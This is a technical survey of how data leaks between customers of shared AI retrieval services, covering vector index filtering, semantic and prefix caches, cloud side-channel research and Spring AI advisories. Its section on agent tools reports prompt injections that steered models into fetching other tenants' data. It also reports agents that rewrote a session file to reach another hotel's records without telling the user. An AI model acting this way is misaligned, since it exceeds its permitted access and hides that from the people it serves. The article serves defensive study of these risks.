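# Cross-tenant leakage through shared retrieval indexes and semantic caches

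## How customers share one AI service

Cross-tenant leakage is the passage of information from one customer, or tenant, of a shared computing service to another. For example, a software firm might sell a question-answering assistant to several hundred companies, load each company's contracts, manuals and support tickets into it, and run everything on one set of databases, caches and models. Each tenant's data should be invisible to the others, so software rules keep the tenants apart. Leakage happens when a rule fails, or when a shared part of the system reveals information that no rule covers.

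Most of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the service fetches relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question, so the model can use material that wasn't in its training data. If a provider builds a separate system for each tenant, its costs grow with the number of tenants instead of with use, as Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent*. Even a customer that asks three questions a week would need its own database and model servers.

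### One question, step by step

Suppose an employee of a building contractor asks such an assistant how much notice the firm must give its crane supplier. Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* describes how a request like this is handled. An identity provider confirms who the employee is. The application passes the question, with a token that carries the employee's authorization, to an orchestrator, the program that runs the remaining steps. The orchestrator collects documents that the employee is allowed to see, adds them to the prompt, sends the prompt to the model and returns the answer. The components after the login may serve every tenant, and only the token ties this request to the contractor. Arceo and Narsing assume that the login system maps each token to the right tenant, and their design has no defence if it does not.

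To search by meaning, the orchestrator has an embedding model turn the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts lie close together. The service has already done this for every passage in every tenant's documents. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which *ContextCache* (2025), a design for reusing chatbot answers, writes as (E₁ · E₂) / (‖E₁‖ ‖E₂‖). The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists treated as arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. A clause headed "Termination of hire" can score high against the employee's question even if they share almost no words, and the score doesn't depend on who owns the clause.

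The simplest search compares the question's embedding with every stored one, which is exact but far too slow for a very large store. Providers therefore use a vector index, a data structure that quickly finds the stored embeddings closest to the query's without examining most of the store. This is called approximate nearest-neighbour search because it sometimes misses a close match. *Curator* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the common indexes into two families. A graph index links each embedding to some of its near neighbours. The search starts at a fixed point and keeps moving to a linked neighbour closer to the query until none is closer. It then explores outward from there, keeping a list of the best candidates. In HNSW, one of the most popular graph indexes, the path length grows only with the logarithm of the store's size. A cluster index such as IVF groups the embeddings beforehand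 and records the centre of each group. The search compares the query with the centres and examines only the members of the few closest groups. A cluster index takes less memory because it keeps one centre per group, while a graph index keeps a list of links for every embedding. In a shared index, the links and groups mix tenants, so the path to the contractor's clause may run through other firms' documents.

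A shared index therefore needs a tenant filter. Arceo and Narsing define the documents a search may return as {d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}, meaning the documents d that are relevant enough to the question q and that the policy P lets the user u see. The database usually stores a tenant label or an access list with each embedding, and designs differ in when they check it. Pre-filtering finds everything the tenant may see and then searches only that. Post-filtering searches everyone's data and then removes what the user may not see. If the database fetches the twenty closest passages in order to keep ten, fewer than ten may remain when the tenant owns a small part of the store. Single-stage filtering checks each embedding as the search reaches it, and Jin and colleagues reported in 2024 that major vector databases had already adopted it. All three methods fail if the query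 lacks a filter, because the search then covers every tenant's documents.

Filters also slow down search. *Curator* (Jin, Maggs and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same project, explains why for graph indexes. If each point needs m links to neighbours the tenant may see, and the tenant may see a fraction s of the store, each point needs about m/s links in total. For a tenant with 1% of the data, 16 useful links per point would require 1,600 links in total. With fewer, the tenant's documents split into disconnected groups that the search cannot reach. Cluster indexes avoid this problem, but each cluster holds only a few permitted passages, so the search has to visit many more clusters.

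Running the model is the expensive step, and many services try to avoid it with a semantic cache, a store of past answers that the service reuses when a new question is similar enough to an old one. The cache again uses embeddings to compute a similarity score. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) describes how a similarity threshold decides what happens next. If the score is above the threshold, the user receives the stored answer, and if it is below, the model runs. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), citing work on a user-side cache, puts the share of queries that resemble earlier ones at about 31%. *SemanticALLI* (2026) reports that a cache of whole answers had a 38.7% hit rate at a threshold of 0.90 in a business setting, and each hit saved the entire cost of an answer. These are good savings, but the figures are weak evidence of how often two unrelated companies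 ask the same thing.

The position of this cache varies. If it sits in front of the search, a hit skips both the search and the tenant filter, so the cache needs its own rule to set its scope, the group of users who may share cached entries. Microsoft's sample configuration for the semantic cache in its Azure gateway divides the cache by the caller's subscription. A narrow scope reduces cache hits. *SemanticALLI* describes a system that keeps one stage separate for each media client and data source, which led to a low hit rate, as expected.

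If no stored answer fits, the prompt goes to the model, where a different kind of cache applies. A language model processes its prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes intermediate values for them called key-value (KV) states. A prefix cache, or KV cache, saves these values and reuses them when a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one. The match must be exact, and the model still generates a new answer, so a prefix cache cannot give one tenant the answer to another's question. It does affect the price and the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. On most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input rate to store a prefix for half an hour and 0.1 times to reuse it. Using the same prefix in ten requests then costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the ordinary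 price of processing it once, instead of 10 times.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not share these caches between organizations. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company's own API also separates workspaces within an organization, while Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service separate caches only by organization. Here "organization" means the model company's customer. The software firm that sells the assistant is one organization, and its several hundred tenants may all sit inside it, so keeping their caches separate depends on the firm. On OpenAI's service, the firm can give each tenant its own cache key, which OpenAI recommends partly as a guard against users who submit guesses and watch for cache hits.

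The model itself comes last. It answers the contractor's question on hardware that also serves other tenants. Running two customers' workloads on the same physical machine is called co-residency. Arceo and Narsing calculate that sharing reduces the number of model deployments from N × M to M, for N tenants and M models, so 200 tenants using 3 models need 3 deployments instead of 600. They consider a shared model safe provided that only permitted documents enter the prompt, since a model may repeat anything in its prompt. This argument doesn't cover what the model learned in training.

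### Logical and physical partition

A logical partition separates tenants by a label and a rule inside a shared store, while a physical partition gives each tenant its own index, cache or machine. Vendors use "physical" loosely. Zilliz's *Implement Multi-tenancy* describes three options that it calls physical: a database per tenant for up to 1,024 tenants, a collection (roughly, a table) per tenant for up to 16,384, and a partition per tenant inside one collection. A fourth option supports millions of tenants but spreads them over 16 partitions. Only a label separates tenants in the same partition, and Zilliz calls that isolation "relatively weak". Pinecone uses "physical" for namespaces, which are separately stored sections of a single index. Weaviate's *Multi-tenancy operations* puts each tenant on its own shard, a slice of the database, but none of these arrangements guarantees a tenant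 its own machine.

The vendors also give conflicting advice. Qdrant's *Configure Multitenancy* recommends one shared collection with a tenant field, because each extra collection adds overhead, and dedicated shards for the few large tenants. MongoDB also recommends a shared collection, and says separate ones add no isolation because its guarantees apply to the whole database. Pinecone recommends a namespace per tenant to lower the risk of a bug that searches the wrong tenant's data. Both MongoDB and Pinecone can be right, because Pinecone is concerned with programming mistakes rather than the database's guarantees. Namespaces do limit the effect of such mistakes. A query that omits the tenant field in a shared collection searches every tenant's data, whereas a Pinecone query always goes to one namespace, so a mistake can expose the wrong tenant's data but not everyone's at once.

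In 2024 tests by Jin and colleagues, separate indexes for each tenant were on average 37.2 times faster than a shared, filtered index but took 10.1 times more memory. The data came from a photo collection in which about ten tenants, on average, had access to each item, so separate indexes stored the same vectors many times. Rival companies have few documents in common, so the extra memory should be much smaller for them. Pinecone's prices even favour separation. With 100 tenants of one gigabyte each, a search costs 1 billing unit in the tenant's own namespace and 100 in a shared one, because the shared search scans everything. The remaining drawbacks are mostly administrative. Microsoft advises against a store per tenant where tenants are many and small, as in consumer products, because of the running costs and because the provider may hit the platform's limits on the number of stores.

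### What can leak, and to whom

In a direct return, the service gives one tenant another tenant's data. For example, search results might include a passage from a competitor's contract, or a semantic cache might return an answer that the model wrote for another tenant.

In an inference, a tenant learns from the service's behaviour that another tenant's data exist, or what they contain, without seeing any of the text. Behaviour that reveals hidden data in this way, such as timing or scores, is called a side channel. Shared parts easily create side channels. For example, a reply may start sooner because an earlier prompt had already filled the prefix cache. Qdrant warns that its keyword scores are based by default on word statistics from all the tenants in a shard, so one tenant's documents affect another's scores.

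In embedding inversion, someone who has obtained embeddings uses them to reconstruct the original text or infer facts about it.

The people who might learn about other tenants differ in access and intent. An accidental neighbour is a user who stumbles on another tenant's data during normal work. A probing customer has the same ordinary access, an account and a question box, but deliberately uses it to find out about others. A copy holder has the store itself or a backup, and could be an intruder or an employee of the hosting company.

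| | Direct return | Inference | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental neighbour | Yes, when a filter or cache fails in normal use | Hardly: an odd delay means nothing without a guess to check | No |
| Probing customer | Yes, where the same failures exist | Yes, with ordinary access alone | Only if the service hands out stored embeddings |
| Copy holder | Needs no failure: can read any text in the copy | Not from timing, which needs the running service | Yes, even where the copy holds no text |

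A logical partition doesn't protect data from someone who has copied it, because the copy includes the tenant labels but not the software that enforces them. A physical partition limits the damage to the stores that the person copied. The semantic cache is one of the stores that can be copied, and it holds past answers that the service can return word for word.

Security designs often cover only part of this table. Arceo and Narsing aim to stop a malicious tenant, a compromised client program and a faulty tool, but explicitly exclude insiders with access to the infrastructure, a compromised server, and side channels through timing or caches. Their guarantee therefore applies to data returned directly to neighbours and probing customers. A provider that followed their design exactly would still have to deal separately with inference from cache timing and embeddings in a stolen backup.

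## What cloud research found about customers on the same machine

Cloud companies put many customers on one physical machine long before they sold AI services, and most of what researchers know about leaks between customers who share a machine comes from that older business. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) examined Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual machines. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer, but several share one physical server. The researchers assumed that Amazon was honest and studied what one ordinary paying customer could do to another. The attacker first had to get a virtual machine onto the same server as a chosen target, and then learn something about the target from there.

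### Landing beside a target

Ristenpart and colleagues first tried brute force. They chose 1,686 public web servers on EC2 as stand-in targets and launched 1,785 virtual machines over 18 days. Amazon kept reusing the same physical servers, so these virtual machines landed on only 78 of them, but they still shared a server with 141 of the targets, or 8.4%.

The researchers did much better against a single target by exploiting Amazon's tendency to place virtual machines launched at about the same time on the same servers. They launched a victim from one account and, within five minutes, 20 machines from another. In 12 of 30 trials, one of the 20 ended up on the victim's server, at a cost of a few dollars. The success rate was no lower when they waited two days before launching the 20 machines.

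Amazon later changed its network so that customers could no longer see the internal addresses that had revealed their neighbours. In *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015) partly credit the 2009 paper for similar changes across the industry, and found that none of the older tests for co-residency still worked reliably. Their new test uses the path to memory that all the virtual machines on a server share. If one machine overloads that path, the others slow down.

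They used this test to measure placement on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with at least 190 runs on each. Their benchmark for what counts as easy was random placement, where a provider puts each new machine at random on one of N servers and the target occupies v of them. Each of the attacker's launches misses with probability 1 − v/N, so the chance that at least one of a launches succeeds is 1 − (1 − v/N)^a. They set N at 1,000, which favours the attacker because real data centres are far larger. Ten launches against ten targets should then succeed about 10% of the time.

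On Microsoft's cloud, an attacker who launched ten virtual machines soon after the target's almost always got one onto the same physical machine. The same was true in the smaller Amazon and Google data centres if the attacker waited a little. Matching that success rate under random placement would take 688 virtual machines instead of ten and cost about $114 more. The most expensive run in the study cost about $8. The network changes had made neighbours harder to recognize, but sharing a machine with a target was still cheap.

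On serverless platforms, customers upload only code, and the provider decides where to run it, often for just a few minutes at a time. *Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker on one such platform, Google Cloud Run, could still run programs on the same servers as a victim. The researchers recognized servers by a processor clock that counts from the moment the machine starts, since two programs that work out the same start time are very likely on the same machine. Cloud Run spreads a program over many servers when demand for it surges, and by exploiting this they occupied 904 servers at once, out of at least 1,702 in the largest data centre, for about $23. They always reached at least one running copy of the victim program, and between 61% and 100% of the copies, depending on the data centre and the victim's account. Google classed the finding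 as an abuse risk and passed it to its Trust & Safety team.

Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, repeated the exercise on Microsoft's Azure Functions. Their programs covered 230 machines on average and reached the victim's machine in all five attempts, and the experiments cost under $25 in total. Microsoft did not class this as a vulnerability, because it already has defences against side channels. That is a reasonable reply only if those defences work, which the study did not test because it dealt with placement and did not try to extract anything.

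A provider can make it harder for an attacker to share a server with a victim in two ways. Shao and colleagues propose putting each customer's programs on servers that the customer already uses, or else on the server with the fewest other customers. In their simulation, 50 attacker accounts then landed on the victim's server 31% of the time, compared with 100% under a scheduler modelled on Google's. The slowdown was small. The other way is to give customers their own servers, which Ristenpart and colleagues considered the only foolproof solution. They argued that the extra cost need never exceed that of one physical machine, which is trivial for a customer with hundreds of machines but almost the entire bill for a small customer. Shao and colleagues priced a service with 30 million requests a year at $17 a month on Amazon's serverless platform and at least $323 on a dedicated server. The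 contractor's software firm faces the same problem when it considers a separate database for every tenant.

### Learning something from a neighbour

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a processor cache, which is different from the semantic and prefix caches of AI services. If a neighbour's work pushes a customer's data out of this cache, the customer's next read of that data takes longer, and the delay shows that the neighbour was active.

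Ristenpart and colleagues used such delays on EC2 to estimate how many requests a neighbouring web server was receiving, in tests with 0, 50, 100 and 200 requests a minute. On a machine in their own laboratory, they also detected a neighbour's keystrokes, missing 5% of them. The times between keystrokes can help reconstruct a password. The researchers did not steal any cryptographic keys, and they expected that to be difficult on EC2 because of noise from other customers and because programs moved between processor cores.

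No one demonstrated a similar attack in a modern serverless cloud until 2024, when *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues) reported one against a program on Google Cloud Run that was signing messages. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns enough bits of these numbers over several signatures can work out the signing key. The attack took 19 seconds on average once the attacker's program shared a server with its target. It found a signal in 47 of 52 pairs of programs, and from those recovered a median of 81% of the secret bits, with about 3% of the recovered bits wrong.

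Most of the work went into dealing with noise. Existing methods for preparing the attack took 10 to 24 times as long on Cloud Run as on a quiet machine. At that rate, the full preparation would have taken at least 14.6 hours, while programs on such platforms often stay on a server for only minutes. The researchers cut the preparation to 2.4 minutes. They then had to find the part of the cache that the victim was using. In one example, they recorded 50 accesses to the right part and 48 to a wrong one, so counting accesses could not identify the right one. But the victim's program went through its secret number in a loop, and its accesses came at regular intervals of about 2.4 millionths of a second, unlike those of other customers.

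The attack has limits. The victim belonged to the researchers and ran an outdated version of a cryptographic library with a known weakness, and they knew how its code was laid out in memory. In a security paper about its own servers, Amazon had dismissed this kind of attack as impractical. *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (2025), by the same group, reports that cloud vendors remain sceptical about both placement on a victim's machine and extraction of its secrets. Their scepticism about placement is hard to defend. The evidence on extraction shows that noise alone won't protect a customer, but it doesn't show that well-maintained software leaks its keys.

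### When a storage service already has the file

The closest precedent for a shared semantic cache is deduplication in online storage, which doesn't require customers to share a processor. If a thousand people upload the same file, the provider can keep a single copy. This saves the most space when it works across all users. In client-side deduplication, the user's software first checks with the server and uploads a file only if the server requests it. *RARE*, by Pooranian, Chen and colleagues, gives Dropbox as an example of a service that benefits from this.

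Deduplication also leaks information: if the server doesn't request a file, somebody must have stored it already. Harnik, Pinkas and Shulman-Peleg (2010), in *Side Channels in Cloud Services*, warned that this gives deduplication across users serious privacy implications, although they thought simple mechanisms could greatly reduce the risk. Armknecht, Boyd and colleagues (2017), in *Side channels in deduplication*, describe the leak as a noisy side channel and study how much efficiency a provider must give up to limit it.

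It hardly matters if a stranger learns that someone has stored a popular installation file, but it matters more if a document's existence is secret or the document has only a few possible versions. For example, if a standard letter has one blank, a match on one filled-in version reveals what somebody's letter contains.

Later work shows how hard it is to close this leak while keeping the savings from deduplication. *Proofs of Ownership* (Halevi, Harnik and colleagues, 2011) describes a check in which the user's software must prove that it holds a file before the server treats it as a duplicate. The check adds little overhead and stops people from claiming files they don't have. It can't stop someone who has guessed the contents correctly, because that person does hold the file. Moving deduplication inside the storage system, where users can't see it, doesn't close the leak either. *DUPEFS*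 (Bacs, Musaev and colleagues) shows that the file systems ZFS and Btrfs still reveal through timing whether a piece of data has a duplicate, and that this can leak data over a network.

### Shared machines in AI clouds

Companies that rent out AI hardware have the same problems as older clouds, and some have simpler ones too. In 2024 the security firm Wiz reported that a customer could upload a malicious model to Hugging Face or Replicate, which run models for many customers, and use it to reach shared parts of the service. The attacks exploited shared software and didn't rely on timing. Both companies fixed the faults.

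The broadest recent evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that ranks "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI processors. For *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. Using published vulnerabilities and ordinary administration tools, they found several ways for tenants to see one another's data.

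One provider gave each tenant a monitoring dashboard that filtered out other tenants' machines only on the screen. The key behind the dashboard could read everyone's records, including those of banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. The records included how many requests customers' models received and their time to first token, so a tenant could look up information that a side-channel attacker would have to infer. On another cluster, a network setting left over from installation let the testers list 532 machines and connections, with names that identified other customers.

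In the worst case, a provider ran one control system for many tenants on shared servers, with some software more than two years out of date. The testers used a second account of their own to show that one tenant could run commands inside another. One of the real tenants was a well-known company that sells answers from open models, so its customers' prompts were exposed to every other tenant of the provider. The provider had built this setup on software from vCluster. In *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), vCluster replied that the provider had ignored vCluster's documentation, and Nanos and colleagues agree.

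Nanos and colleagues also tried NVIDIAscape, a 2025 flaw named by Wiz in software that gives containers access to NVIDIA's processors. Containers are a lighter form of separation than virtual machines. On multiple providers, the flaw still let the testers break out of a container and take control of the virtual machine around it. They stopped there, and the virtual machine still separated them from other tenants.

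These are individual cases, so they don't show how common each fault is. SemiAnalysis sells research on this market, and vCluster sells tenant isolation. But the testers showed the faults to the providers, who either confirmed a fix or had it checked. Exploiting these faults took far less effort than recovering part of a secret number on Cloud Run. A provider with an unfiltered monitoring key should fix that before it works on processor caches.

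### Three conditions for a side channel

Misconfigured clusters expose data directly, whereas attackers using the processor and storage methods had to infer it. That inference works only if the attacker shares a resource with the target, the target's activity produces a signal in that resource that can be distinguished from noise, and the attacker can tie the signal to the target rather than to another customer.

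In the cloud studies, getting onto the same machine as a target took money and some luck. If an AI service keeps one semantic cache or vector index for all its tenants, every tenant shares it with the others from the first login, so v/N in the placement formula is 1 and a single attempt is enough. Very large indexes are a partial exception, because the database may spread documents over several shards, and two tenants affect each other's search statistics only where their documents are on the same shard.

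The signal is also usually stronger with semantic and prefix caches. The attack on Cloud Run depended on events a few millionths of a second apart, whereas a semantic cache hit skips the model altogether and a prefix cache hit skips the work on every matching token. Providers build these caches to make hits faster, just as storage services use deduplication to avoid uploads, so the intended benefit is also what leaks information. A provider could delay hits until they looked like misses, which would still save computing but would lose the speed for customers.

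Measurements are still noisy, especially if the attacker takes them from across a network. Varadarajan and colleagues tried to detect a neighbour through its public website alone. With three web servers behind the site, the average response time rose from 4.66 to 10.6 milliseconds when their program disturbed the shared memory. With nine, the difference was too small to use, because most requests went to servers they weren't disturbing.

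Identifying the victim behind a signal does not become easier in the same way. In the cloud studies, the researchers could send requests to the victim's program and watch for a reaction. One tenant of a software firm can't normally make another tenant ask a question, so the attacker has to rely on the content. Deduplication has the same limit, since a match proves that somebody has the file but doesn't identify them. If several hundred companies share a cache, a hit on "How do I reset my password?" reveals almost nothing. A hit on a question about the contractor's dispute with a named crane supplier points to one firm, but the attacker must already suspect the dispute to ask about it.

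## When a search returns another customer's documents

A search without a working tenant filter can return the text of another customer's documents, and the model may quote it in the answer. The attacker doesn't have to infer the data, as they would with a side channel.

### Why the best match may belong to someone else

Similarity scores ignore ownership, so another company's document ranks higher whenever its wording is closer to the question. In *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, Eric (2026) tested this with refund policies for two invented companies, Alpha and Beta. For a question about Alpha's refund period, Alpha's policy scored 0.716 and Beta's, which Eric had written to resemble the question, scored 0.805. Without a tenant filter, the top result was Beta's policy, which gave a refund period of 365 days instead of Alpha's 30. With the filter, the search returned Alpha's policy.

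The filter checks only who owns a document. Eric also gave Alpha an unapproved policy that promised 180 days. It scored 0.783 and ranked above the approved policy even with the filter on.

Arceo and Narsing ran a larger test with three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. They sent 300 questions in which a user of one tenant asked for another tenant's material. Without access checks, 98% to 100% of these questions returned at least one passage that the user had no right to see, and with the checks on, none did.

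The first figure is so high because the users were looking for other tenants' documents, and a good search engine finds what people look for. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would accidentally retrieve another tenant's text. In a separate test by Arceo and Narsing, 52% of unfiltered queries leaked, but that figure also depends on how they built the data, since they used artificial embeddings that made different tenants' passages nearly identical.

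In Arceo and Narsing's design, the server labels each document with its owner's attributes when it enters the system, and every passage cut from the document inherits the label. When a user searches, the server compares the user's attributes, such as role, team and project, with those of the store and then with those of each passage. This is called attribute-based access control. The server denies access unless a rule explicitly allows it, and only the permitted passages go into the prompt. Arceo and Narsing also sent 90 prompt injections, which are texts written to make a model ignore its rules. None retrieved another tenant's data with the checks on, compared with 62% to 80% with the checks off.

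The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search: about 14 to contact the login server, about 5 to look up the tenant's store, and less than 1 to evaluate the policy. A model takes three to seven seconds to answer through a commercial service and about 0.45 seconds on the researchers' own processor, so the delay is at most about 4% of the model's response time.

The filter worked equally well when the customer's own software ran the steps between question and answer, but only if that software called the protected search. An attacker who controlled the software could call an unprotected search instead. To prevent this, Arceo and Narsing moved all the steps to the server, which added about three seconds per request and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle at high load. They measured the time to a complete answer, and they expect users to notice less of the delay if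 the answer appears as the model writes it.

Arceo and Narsing also measured post-filtering, which their software falls back on if the database can't filter during the search. It fetched five times as many passages as it needed. Nothing leaked, but recall, the share of correct results it found among the top five, fell from 1.000 with 100 passages in the store to 0.100 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. The contractor's data would be safe in such a system, but the assistant would almost never find the crane contract. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter during the search.

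Their results show that a correct filter works whenever it runs. How often it is missing or wrong depends on the developers and where they put the filtering rule.

### Where the tenant rule can sit

| Place | What applies the rule | How it fails | What a failure can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prompt | An instruction to the model | The model misjudges a request or follows an attacker's text | Anything the model can request or already has in its prompt |
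| Application code | A filter that programmers add to queries or apply to the results | One query lacks the filter, or the filter mishandles a value | Potentially every tenant's data |
| Database engine | A policy attached to the stored data | The policy misses a linked table, or someone changes the tenant setting | Whatever the policy misses |
| Signed credential | A list of tenants that the login system has signed | The list is wrong or covers more than the task needs | The tenants on the list |

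The signed credential works together with the other three. It determines which tenants a request covers, but the application or database still has to apply the filter.

#### In the prompt

Relying on the prompt is riskiest with AI agents, which get data by calling tools, small programs whose inputs the model chooses. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, studied this risk in a hotel-management system that their organization runs, where each hotel is a tenant. A conventional tool takes a hotel's identifier from the model, checks that the user may see that hotel, and returns its bookings. If the user manages several hotels, the check passes whichever of them the model picks. An attacker can influence that choice by planting text in an email or a database record that the model reads. The paper's title refers to the "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program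 that someone tricks into misusing its authority, and adds "stochastic" because the model's choices are partly random.

The study covered 373 trials with eight model configurations. The user had access to three hotels and was working in one of them, and any data from the other two counted as a leak. Such a leak is mild because the user was entitled to see data from all three. It becomes serious if an outsider's text steers the model and the outsider can see the result.

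In 41 trials with the conventional tool, the user made an ordinary-sounding request for a comparison with another hotel. In 26 of them, the model requested the other hotel's data, and the tool returned it every time. The other 15 trials used three versions of GPT-5.6, which all declined. When the attacker posed as a system authority or hid a command in a guest's note, Gemini 3.1 Pro complied in 27 of 36 attempts and GPT-5.4 mini in 18 of 36, while Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 versions never complied.

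Baig and colleagues then kept the same tool and added a standing instruction never to fetch another hotel's data. Nothing leaked in 33 trials with the comparison request, but 15 of these used the GPT-5.6 versions, which had declined even without the instruction. The evidence that the instruction helped therefore comes from Claude, which leaked in all 18 trials without it and in none of 18 with it. By the statistical method the researchers used for their own figures, 18 clean trials are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18%. They didn't try the instruction on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini, the models that attackers had swayed most often. Even a failure rate of one in a thousand would mean 100 leaks a day in a service that handles 100,000 such requests daily.

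#### In application code

A user can't get ordinary code to skip the tenant filter by rewording a request, but programmers can forget to add the filter. A service with 40 tools and 30 tables of tenant data may need it in as many as 1,200 places. A query without the filter still runs and returns plausible results, without an error message.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared two designs with 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. In one, application code searched the embeddings, looked up the documents' details separately and then filtered the results. In the other, the PostgreSQL database applied the tenant filter as part of a single query. When they simulated bugs in the application's filter, 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked, compared with none when the database did the filtering.

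This comparison is weak evidence for the second design, which Budigi and Sirigiri advocate. The 0.2% rate represents two queries and depends on the bugs they chose to simulate, so it doesn't show how often real filters fail. They also ran both designs on PostgreSQL, not on a specialized vector database. Finally, they write that nobody can forget the filter in their design, but a programmer has to write the tenant condition in their sample query and can leave it out unless the database adds it automatically.

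Baig and colleagues protect their live hotel system with stricter application code. All queries must go through one module that always adds the tenant filter and stops with an error if given a handwritten query. This catches forgotten filters, but the module's account can still read every table, so any code that gets around the module can read every tenant's data.

#### In the database

Some databases, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server, offer row-level security. An administrator attaches the tenant rule to a table, and the database adds it to every query on that table. MySQL, which the hotel system uses, has no such feature. Baig and colleagues imitated it by giving the application access only to filtered views of the tables. A query that tries to read a table directly gets an error instead of other hotels' data. They tested this on a local copy because changing the live database required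 formal approval.

The database version was also faster for users with many hotels, taking about 1.5 seconds with 20 hotels, compared with 10.1 seconds for the application module. The module's time jumped from 1.1 to 10 seconds between 10 and 15 hotels, when the database stopped using its tenant index. Baig and colleagues blame the lack of an index covering both the tenant and the deletion date, but could not add one to the live system to check.

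How programmers write the rule also affects query speed. For a user with several hotels, the rule has to check against a list, and some versions of that check prevent the database from using its tenant index. The slowest version took 5.8 seconds and the fastest one that could run inside the database took 0.1 seconds, with identical results. These were ordinary database lookups, so the times don't carry over to vector search.

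A rule on one table does not protect the tables linked to it. If a guest of one hotel later books a different one, the new booking can point to a customer record that the first hotel created. In the worst case Baig and colleagues found, 15.72% of rows pointed to another hotel's record. A query that filtered the bookings but not the customer records would have shown names and telephone numbers from other hotels.

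#### In a credential the caller can't alter

Baig and colleagues also tested a tool with no hotel identifier. The server took the hotel from the session, so the model could not name a different one. In 56 trials with the comparison request, the tool never accepted a call for another hotel's data.

Even so, agents retrieved another hotel's data in 12 of the 56 trials. A plain file recorded which hotel the session belonged to, and these agents also had general access to the computer, so they changed the record or made a new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 11 of 13 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 1 of 13, and no agent told the user. The researchers' first detector caught only 5 of the 12 cases because it looked for unfamiliar files, and in the other 7 the agent had edited the file it was supposed to use.

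The live system takes the list of hotels from a credential that the login system signs cryptographically, so an agent that edits the list invalidates the signature. Baig and colleagues sent the live server seven requests with missing, altered or unsigned credentials, and it rejected all seven. They conclude that stopping the model from naming a tenant is not enough if the model can rewrite the record that names one.

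A signed credential would be enough for the contractor's employee, who belongs to one tenant, but not for an outside accountant who works for several of the software firm's customers. The accountant's credential covers all of them, so it can't stop an agent from mixing one client's records into another's report. To prevent that, the server would have to limit each session to one client.

### Filters that exist and still fail

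Spring AI is an open-source framework for adding AI features to Java programs. Between March and August 2026, Spring published four advisories about isolation faults in it. In each case, a programmer could have set an isolation rule and still exposed data.

Three of the faults involve escaping. A database query mixes commands with values, such as a tenant's name. Escaping marks special characters in a value so that the database treats them as plain text. If a program omits this step, a value the user typed can change the query.

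Spring's *RediSearch Query via Unescaped TAG Filter Values in RedisVectorStore* (26 March 2026) describes CVE-2026-22744, a security flaw in how Spring AI searched embeddings stored in Redis. Spring AI built search filters from values it had not escaped, so a user who controlled one of those values could change the filter. In a shared index, that filter may be all that keeps tenants apart. Spring rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it in Spring AI 1.0.5 and 1.1.4.

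CVE-2026-40966 affected chat memory, which stores earlier messages so that the model can refer to them. Spring AI filtered these messages by conversation identifier. Spring's *VectorStoreChatMemoryAdvisor conversation scoping can lead to cross-tenant memory exfiltration* (2026) explains that the flaw affected only applications that took this identifier from user input. A user could include filter logic in the identifier and read other people's conversations, including passwords and other secrets. Spring rated the flaw as medium and fixed it in versions 1.0.6 and 1.1.5.

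The next fault, CVE-2026-41712, did not require an attacker. If a programmer did not set a conversation identifier, Spring AI supplied a default, so different users' messages could end up under the same identifier. According to Spring's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), versions 1.0.7 and 1.1.6 remove the default, and an application that omits the identifier now stops with an error. Some programs that appeared to work will therefore fail, but that is better than silently combining users' conversations.

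The escaping problem returned in version 2.0.0. Spring's *RediSearch Tag Injection in RedisChatMemoryRepository Allows Cross-Conversation Data Exposure* (20 August 2026) describes CVE-2026-59319. One function for searching chat memory in Redis did not escape its input, although three others in the same part of the code did. An attacker could use that function to retrieve the messages of every conversation in the index. Spring's developers found the flaw, an outside researcher later reported it independently, and version 2.0.1 fixes it.

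Spring reported no real attacks in the four advisories, so they show how filters can fail but not how much data has leaked. They also show how hard it is to eliminate one kind of mistake by fixing each instance as it turns up. A company on the 1.0 line needed three upgrades in 43 days to fix the first three faults. If it had stopped after the first upgrade, its chat memory would still have been exposed to the other two.

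These cases also expose a gap in Arceo and Narsing's guarantee, which assumes that the database faithfully applies the filters it receives. In the two Redis escaping cases, the database could do so and still return the wrong data, because the framework had already let the user change the query.

### What OWASP recommends

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, keeps a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August. Vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09:2026) are ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

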